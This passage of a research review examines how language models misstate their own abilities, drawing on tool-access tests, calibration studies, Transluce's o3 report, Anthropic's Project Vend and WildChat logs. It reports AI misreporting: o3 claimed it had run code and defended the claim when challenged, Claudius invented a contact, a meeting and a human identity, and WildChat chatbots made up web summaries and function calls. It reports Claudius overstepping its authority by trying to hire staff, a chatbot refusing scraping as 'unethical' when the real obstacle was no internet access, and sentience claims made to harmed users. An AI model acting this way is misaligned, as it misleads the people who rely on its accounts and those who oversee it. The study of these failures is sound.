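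| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 94% | 70% | 42% |
| GPT-4o | 100% | 6% | 18% |
| Qwen 72B | 94% | 3% | 8% |
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 2% | 2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 99% | 36% | 19% |
| Llama 3 405B | 100% | 2% | 11% |

GPT-4o said "yes" almost regardless of whether it had the tool, so its answer was hardly a report about its tools. Šekrst makes a similar point in comparing a learned disclaimer to a recording. Claude's answers depended much more on what was in the tool list. Size alone doesn't explain the differences, since the middle-sized Llama noticed far more than the largest.

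Some of the missing tools did things a model might manage without them, such as telling a random joke, so a "yes" wasn't always an overstatement. Among missing tools that a person couldn't easily replace, Claude noticed 85% and GPT-4o still noticed only 9%. GPT-4o completed 11% of those tasks, so most of its claims to be equipped for them were wrong.

Noticing that a tool was missing didn't make a model better at the task. GPT-4o solved 28% of the requests with missing tools, and Claude solved 25%. A developer who judged models only by completed tasks would have had no reason to prefer Claude, even though it described its access more accurately. Kalai and colleagues describe the same incentive for factual questions.

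Models also rarely point out that a question is missing information unless asked. *Wrong with Confidence* tested models on questions that lacked a necessary detail, such as which person or place the question was about. Models sometimes asked for clarification, but of the 471 answers they attempted, only 27 pointed out the gap or stated what the model had assumed. The rest read as if the question had been complete. About half of the 471 answers were wrong.

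A model playing an all-knowing computer would presumably claim to have whatever tools the task required, as GPT-4o did in the tool test. So would a model that had learned to say "yes" to requests in general. To tell the two apart, researchers could ask "Are you missing any tools?" A model in the habit of agreeing would say yes, while one playing an all-knowing computer would say no.

### Predicting success at a task

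Models usually overestimate their chances of success before they start a task. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) asked models from the GPT, Llama and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 programming tasks, and then had them try. All were overconfident on average, though most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could solve. More capable Claude models were steadily less overconfident, but there was no such trend in the other two families.

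Newer models also overestimate their abilities. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models predicted whether they could complete tasks on a computer's command line. On the easier of two tests, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 percentage points and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38. The models lowered their predictions on the harder test, but their actual success rates fell further, so the gaps grew to 15 and 41 points.

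Models are still too optimistic when they judge finished work. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had three models attempt 100 difficult software repairs. A second copy of each model then reviewed the proposed repairs and estimated the chance that each one worked.

| Model | Average estimate after reviewing the repair | Actual success rate |
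|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

In one case, a model that had seen only the task estimated a 45% chance of success, because the solution depended on knowing the exact name of a browser setting. The same model raised its estimate to 82% after reviewing code that looked plausible but failed.

When the models reviewed one another's work, GPT rated its own repairs 23 points higher than Gemini's, and Gemini also rated GPT's repairs higher, by 19 points. Both were overconfident about each other's repairs as well as their own. They seem to have accepted code that looked reasonable, whichever model wrote it, so a grand self-image isn't needed to explain the overconfidence. Telling the reviewer to look for bugs lowered the estimates and improved calibration, though GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad repairs.

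*Mirage of Mastery* (2025) suggests another ordinary cause. Its researchers asked models whether they could do a task, then changed the task slightly and asked again. Every model changed its judgement in more than 45% of cases. The researchers think that models rely on familiar solutions and mistake recognising a memorised problem for being able to solve problems of that kind. A model with a fixed belief that it can do anything should have given more consistent answers.

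Experience of failure helps some models but not others. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine jobs, in which they gained $1 for each success and lost $1 for each failure. The jobs were chosen so that the model could do about half of them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet soon learned to turn down about half the jobs, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 remained overconfident, kept accepting jobs at nearly the same rate and made almost nothing. The models chose fairly sensibly given their estimates of how likely they were to succeed, but those estimates were too high.

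In *LADDER*, Yin, Liang and colleagues (2026) found that models could accurately repeat performance figures they had received but struggled to form a reliable view of themselves from their own interactions. A chatbot that correctly quotes its published test scores may therefore still be poor at judging whether it can do the task at hand.

Training can improve a model's judgement of its own abilities. Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, trained models to judge whether they could solve a problem or should seek help. Reinforcement learning struck the best balance between improving judgement and preserving ability, and the improvement carried over to new kinds of problem. Training also changes what a model can do, so the researchers had to compare each trained model's judgements with its new abilities. Blandfort and Pawar ran into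 the same difficulty when they trained models on records of the models' own behaviour. The training changed that behaviour, so the models' descriptions of themselves were partly out of date.

### Models that claim too little

Models sometimes understate their abilities. In the tool test, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Qwen failed about 6% of the time to say that a complete request gave them everything they needed. Kaddour and colleagues found the clearest case when they also asked for estimates during the software repairs. Claude Opus 4.5 put its chance of success at 58% a quarter of the way through, 37% at the halfway point and 17% at three quarters. The actual success rate was 27%, so the estimate at three quarters was too pessimistic. Its confidence fell by about as much on repairs that succeeded, so the drop can't be explained just by the model recognising its failures.

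Such cases count against the idea that stories about all-knowing computers lead models to overstate every claim. The stories could still have an effect that another influence outweighs in some situations. Understatement seems to be much less common than overstatement, at least in coding. Across Kaddour and colleagues' methods, 62% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, while only 11% of the estimates for successful repairs were below 30%.

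Old training text may be one reason models understate their abilities. Most of what a model learns about AI describes weaker systems, because people wrote the text before the model existed. A model could learn from it that chatbots can't search the web or read images, and repeat this after its developers have added both abilities. The example dialogues that Šekrst examined, which often repeat "I don't have access", could have the same effect on a model that later receives a search tool.

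No published study appears to have measured how much outdated text contributes to models understating their abilities. A test could check whether a model underestimates itself mainly on abilities that AI systems gained only recently, rather than on ones they have had for years. Fiction should have the opposite effect for some abilities, because computers in films could recognise faces and search vast archives decades before real ones could.

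## False claims of actions and access in real use

Tests usually involve asking a model directly what it can do or how sure it is. In everyday use, models more often make false claims about themselves while doing some other task. In the two best-known cases, the models described themselves as human workers, one with a laptop and the other in a blazer. Ordinary chat logs contain many more mundane claims, such as having read a web page, and the user had often assumed the model could do this before it claimed to have done so.

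### A laptop and a blazer

In April 2025 the research lab Transluce published its tests of a pre-release version of o3, an OpenAI model that reasons at length before it answers. People and AI agents held more than a thousand conversations with the model, and Transluce used software to search the transcripts for surprising behaviour. The model often claimed to have run code, though it had no tool for doing so. Marks and colleagues recount that it sometimes claimed to have run the code on its own MacBook Pro.

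*User Misconceptions of LLM-Based Conversational Programming Assistants* (O'Brien, Santos Alves and colleagues, 2025) quotes Transluce's report on o3's false claims about its actions, which found that the model "elaborately justifies the fabrications when confronted by the user". In one case, o3 maintained that it had run code and attributed a mistake to copying a number by hand from a screen where it had wrapped onto a second line. HAL blames human error, whereas o3 claimed to have made an error that only a person at a keyboard could make.

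Transluce looked for causes in how OpenAI trains and runs o3. If training rewards correct final answers and nobody checks the model's account of how it reached them, the model receives no penalty for a false account. The product also discards o3's private reasoning after each reply. When a user then asks how it got an answer, the model can no longer see that reasoning, so it may give the explanation that a human programmer would give.

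People disagree about whether such claims are attempts to deceive. One user reported that o3 said it had spent a weekend or an afternoon reading documents that it had processed in 36 seconds. No user would believe this or be any happier for it, so it looks more like improvised human dialogue than a lie told for gain. But developers often use other models to grade answers in training, and such a grader might reward apparent thoroughness even when a person would find the claim absurd. We can't tell from a transcript which explanation is right, because the same sentence would appear either way.

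For about a month in 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, an AI safety evaluation company, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, as described in Anthropic's *Project Vend*. The shop was a small fridge with some baskets on top and an iPad for payment. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and talked to customers on Slack, a workplace messaging service. Andon Labs' staff did the physical work.

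On 31 March, Claudius made up a conversation about restocking with someone called Sarah at Andon Labs. When an employee there pointed out that Sarah didn't exist, it threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have "visited 742 Evergreen Terrace", the family's home address in the cartoon *The Simpsons*, to sign the original contract in person. The next morning it told customers it would deliver their orders in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie.

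Anthropic's employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes. Claudius then tried to send several emails to the company's security team. It eventually realized that it was 1 April, and wrote in its notes that it had met with security and learned that someone had modified it to believe it was human as an April Fools' joke. No such meeting took place, but Claudius gave the staff this explanation and went back to running the shop.

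The system prompt had told the model that it was "a digital agent" and that humans would do the physical tasks, so ignorance doesn't explain this case well. But the same prompt called it the owner of a vending machine and gave it a home office, which suggests a person. Anthropic acknowledges that parts of the set-up were deceptive (the model was told it was using email when it was using Slack) and doesn't know what triggered the episode.

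One detail, the Simpsons' address, did come from fiction. But The Simpsons is about a human family, and Claudius used the address to support a claim to be human. A model can evidently draw on fiction for a false claim about itself without imitating a fictional computer.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase of the experiment, which used Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, with better tools and a second AI agent as chief executive. The account mentions the blazer only as a past event, but it doesn't count false claims, so it can't show that newer models have stopped making them. The newer models still overstated what they could do. When an employee reported thefts from the fridge, Claudius proposed to message the thieves and demand payment, although it had no way to identify them. It also tried to hire the employee as a security officer, which it had no authority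 to do.

In the first phase, Claudius tended to quote low prices and optimistic delivery times without checking either. A simple fix in the second phase was to instruct it to look both up before answering. Its prices rose and its delivery estimates lengthened, and both became more realistic. Anthropic suspects that many of the shop's problems came from training the model to be helpful. Such training could lead a model to promise quick delivery even without an image of itself as infallible.

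### What users assume

Users often credit a chatbot with abilities before it claims any. O'Brien and colleagues looked for such cases in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from April 2023 to May 2024 with a free chatbot that ran on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Because the chatbot's settings are also public, the researchers knew that it couldn't open web pages, run code, make images or remember earlier conversations, and that any claim to have done so was false.

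The researchers used language models to pick out likely cases from 11,429 English-language conversations that contained Python code, then reviewed the candidates by hand. In 450 conversations, the user assumed the chatbot had an ability it lacked. The table shows the four most common assumptions. The third column gives the share of conversations in which the chatbot plainly stated a limit, with a phrase such as "I cannot". The last column gives the share of users who made the same assumption again in another conversation, treating each internet address as one user.

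| What the user assumed the chatbot could do | Conversations | Chatbot stated a limit | Users who assumed it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read web pages | 221 | 25.3% | 18% |
| Calculate like a calculator | 85 | 25.9% | 9% |
| Run code | 84 | 35.7% | 10% |
| Make images, sound or other non-text output | 62 | 62.9% | 0% |

A chatbot that can only write text can pretend to have read a page more easily than it can pretend to have drawn a horse with three heads. That may be why it admitted its limits most often when asked for images, and why nobody in the sample made the mistake of asking for one in two conversations. O'Brien and colleagues also consider another explanation, that people who couldn't get a picture stopped using the chatbot and so left no second conversation. The way they defined the last three categories also made refusals more likely to appear in them.

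The chatbot's false claims in these logs were mostly mundane. A user sent a link to documentation, and the chatbot listed "key points from the linked website" that described a different method from the one on the page. Another user asked the chatbot to test its code if it could, and it replied that it had tested the code against another website. When one user asked for a reminder to phone someone in two days, the chatbot said it had set one for 2 p.m., a time the user hadn't mentioned.

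Some users may have got these expectations from films, but most of the expectations also fit ordinary software. Browsers open links, calculators do sums and phones set reminders. Five people tried to reset the conversation with a command, usually just the word "clear", which is used to clear the screen in command-line programs. OpenAI had also added a code interpreter to its own paid version of GPT-4 in 2023, so a user who had tried or read about that product could reasonably have expected one here.

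The logs don't show what users believed. Someone who sends a link to a chatbot that can't open it may be testing the chatbot, or may have pasted in a homework assignment without reading it closely. O'Brien and colleagues therefore call these *potential* misconceptions. Their counts also leave out every case that the first, automatic search missed, so they don't measure how often users overestimate a chatbot across all conversations.

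### When going along looks like believing

Suppose a user writes, "Read this page and tell me what it recommends." The request makes sense only if the chatbot can read the page. A model that has learned to continue conversations plausibly and to be helpful will tend to reply with a summary, because that is what usually follows such a request. The summary implies that the model has web access. The model may only have failed to question an idea the user introduced, though a reader could easily conclude that the model believes it has access.

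In one WildChat conversation, a user kept asking the chatbot to show the contents of a log file, using a file path that the chatbot had made up as a placeholder. At first it replied correctly that it had no access to any log files and that the path was only an example. Repeated requests then led it to produce contents for the file, along with a script to read it and the script's output, although its access had not changed. It labeled the file as an example, so this was a milder fabrication than claiming to have opened a real one.

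In another conversation, a user playing a game like chess told the chatbot to call a random function to choose the rook's moves. The chatbot reported that the function "returned the number 3". Some turns later, the user asked whether it had really called anything or made the numbers up, and it answered that they were "purely hypothetical examples". Like the Tokyo chatbot's apology, this admission came after the user had suggested it. The chatbot may have been going along with the user both times, in which case neither the claim nor the retraction is good evidence of what the model had learned about itself.

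Details that a model adds unprompted are better evidence of how it represents itself. The chatbot's claim to have set a reminder is weak evidence because the user wanted one, although the chatbot did invent the time of 2 p.m. No customer had asked what Claudius was wearing, so its mention of a blazer is better evidence of the character the model was playing than even many false summaries of web pages would be.

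A researcher could also start a new conversation with the same model, ask in neutral words what it can access, and compare the answers. If the model says it can't open links but summarises one when asked, it was probably going along with the request. If it claims web access in both conversations, the error is more likely to be part of its self-model. The missing-tool tests come close to this, but their questions were also easy to agree with.

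The chatbot's explicit corrections didn't always help, because it could also be wrong about its limits. It refused one request to collect data from a website, saying this was unethical and against OpenAI's policies, when the real obstacle was that it had no internet access. In another case it asked a user to send two files, and said it couldn't receive files only after the user asked how to send them. O'Brien and colleagues recommend that designers display a chatbot's capabilities somewhere other than the chat, for example with icons or a list of specifications in the interface.

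### Conversations that harmed users

The most troubling logs come from people who believe that a chatbot damaged their mental health. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examined 391,562 messages from 19 such users. Some of these users came to the study through a support organisation, and journalists had already written about several of the 19. One user died by suicide while messaging a chatbot. Where the researchers could identify the model, it was usually GPT-4o.

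The researchers defined 28 kinds of message and had a Google model, Gemini 3 Flash, apply the definitions to the whole collection. On average across the 19 users, 21.2% of the chatbot's messages claimed or implied that it was sentient, for instance by saying that it loved the user. A claim to have feelings is a false or at least unsupported self-description, but it isn't a claim to know everything. The category is also weak evidence of which fictional or human character a chatbot resembles, because people say "I love you" to each other every day.

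A separate category is closer to the overstatement associated with an all-knowing computer. It covers messages in which a chatbot misrepresents its abilities, such as by claiming to perform physical tasks or see private data. It also includes certainty about things nobody can verify and promises the chatbot can't keep. Gemini classified 83,342 messages in this category, or an average of 36.7% of each user's chatbot messages.

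That figure is probably much too high. To check it, the researchers had people label 20 messages, 14 of which Gemini had marked as misrepresenting ability. A majority of the labelers agreed with Gemini on only 5 of the 14, a precision of 36%. Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, was 0.25. (The paper's discussion of its limits gives 0.08.) For the sentience category, people agreed with 13 of Gemini's 14 positive labels, and kappa was 0.89.

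If 36% of the labels are right throughout the collection, the true average is closer to 13% than 37%. But 14 messages are far too few for a reliable estimate. With sampling error alone, the share of correct labels could be anywhere from about 16% to 61%, which puts the average between roughly 6% and 22%. The checkers also disagreed fairly often. They voted 2 to 1 against counting a message in which a chatbot claimed to feel the user's feet on the earth, but Moore and colleagues later thought it probably should have counted.

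Even a perfect count would combine claims that suggest very different characters. The researchers showed Gemini what belongs in the category with a message describing a sexual encounter, in which the chatbot claims to have a body. As an example of what doesn't belong, they used a chatbot's statement that it had received the user's "entire core download". This sounds much more like a science-fiction computer, but it is excluded because the definition leaves out claims with no identifiable practical meaning. The category may therefore miss some of the language most useful for tracing fiction's influence.

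Science fiction appears in the study mainly as part of a category for metaphysical themes, which covered 41.7% of chatbot messages on average. The category includes awakening, consciousness and emergence, but also astrology, telepathy and souls, so a message about a computer waking up would get the same label as one about star signs. The count shows that the conversations were often mystical, but not how many drew on stories about AI.

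The researchers' short summaries of each user's conversations are more informative on this point. One user came to believe that the chatbot was omniscient. This is the closest any of the 19 summaries comes to the all-knowing computer, but the user called the chatbot "sacred" and "divine", as one might a god. Another user wrote a screenplay with the chatbot's help, grew attached to one of the characters and had the chatbot play it. A third user thought they had discovered a new branch of mathematics, and the chatbot asked to be addressed as an AGI, a machine with general human-level intelligence.

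Several of these cases began with fiction that the user brought to the conversation. The chatbot played a role in it, sometimes for months, and the user stopped treating the role as fiction. Fiction clearly contributed to the false claims in these cases, but through the conversation rather than through training. The same model might have made no such claims to a user who asked for help with a spreadsheet.

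After a user treated the chatbot as a person, it was about 2.3 times as likely as usual to claim sentience within the next three messages, and about 1.3 times as likely to misrepresent its abilities. This timing fits the idea that how users treat a chatbot influences what it claims, but a user might also start treating a chatbot as a person because it had already claimed to have feelings. Moore and colleagues report these figures as correlations and call for studies that could establish causes.

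The percentages can't be applied to chatbot users in general. The researchers recruited people who reported harm, then left out logs that showed no sign of delusions. They had no comparison group of ordinary users, who might receive many of the same false claims about ability without being harmed. The logs also didn't always include everything a person had written to a chatbot.

### Which image each claim fits

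Marks and colleagues trace the claims about the laptop and the blazer to human characters. The table sorts these and the other main examples by the character each claim suits best. It also includes two claims described earlier, from Google's Gemma and xAI's Grok.

| Claim | System | Closest image |
|---|---|---|
| Ran code on its own laptop and miscopied a number | Pre-release o3 | Human worker |
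| Spent a weekend reading documents | o3 | Human worker |
| Would deliver goods in person, in a blazer | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Human worker |
| Had reviewed a file on a code-sharing site | WildChat chatbot | Human programmer, or software with web access |
| Had set a reminder for 2 p.m. | WildChat chatbot | Human secretary, or a phone |
| Had called a random function | WildChat chatbot | Ordinary software |
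| Offered to continue a conversation it had no record of | WildChat chatbot | Person with a memory, or machine with records |
| Could contact unidentified thieves | Later Claude shopkeeper | Machine that monitors everyone, or a careless manager |
| Could "access" its training text | Gemma | Machine with a library |
| Had knowledge that was "continuously updated" | Grok | Machine with live data |

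Only the last two cases fit the image of the all-knowing computer better than anything else, and xAI had written one of them, the Grok claim, into the system prompt. The three most vivid cases resemble claims a human worker might make. Most of the rest could come from either a person or an ordinary program, so they don't suggest that models are imitating HAL rather than a colleague who falsely claims to have read an email.

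This sorting probably makes the human worker look more important than it is. People remember and publish the claim about the blazer because it is absurd. A chatbot's claim to have checked a live database is believable, since many chatbots can do that, so a user has little reason to question it or send it to a researcher. A collection of famous cases will therefore contain too few false claims that suit a machine. WildChat avoids some of this bias because O'Brien and colleagues searched it systematically and knew what the chatbot could do, but they were looking for users' assumptions and found the chatbot's false claims only along the way.

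The cases are also getting old. The WildChat conversations ended in May 2024, and o3 and Claude Sonnet 3.7 date from early 2025. Chatbots now commonly have the web access and code tools that those users wrongly assumed they had, so "I checked the page" is often true today. Researchers need a record of the model's tool use to tell when it is false, and the chat logs that users save or donate often lack one.
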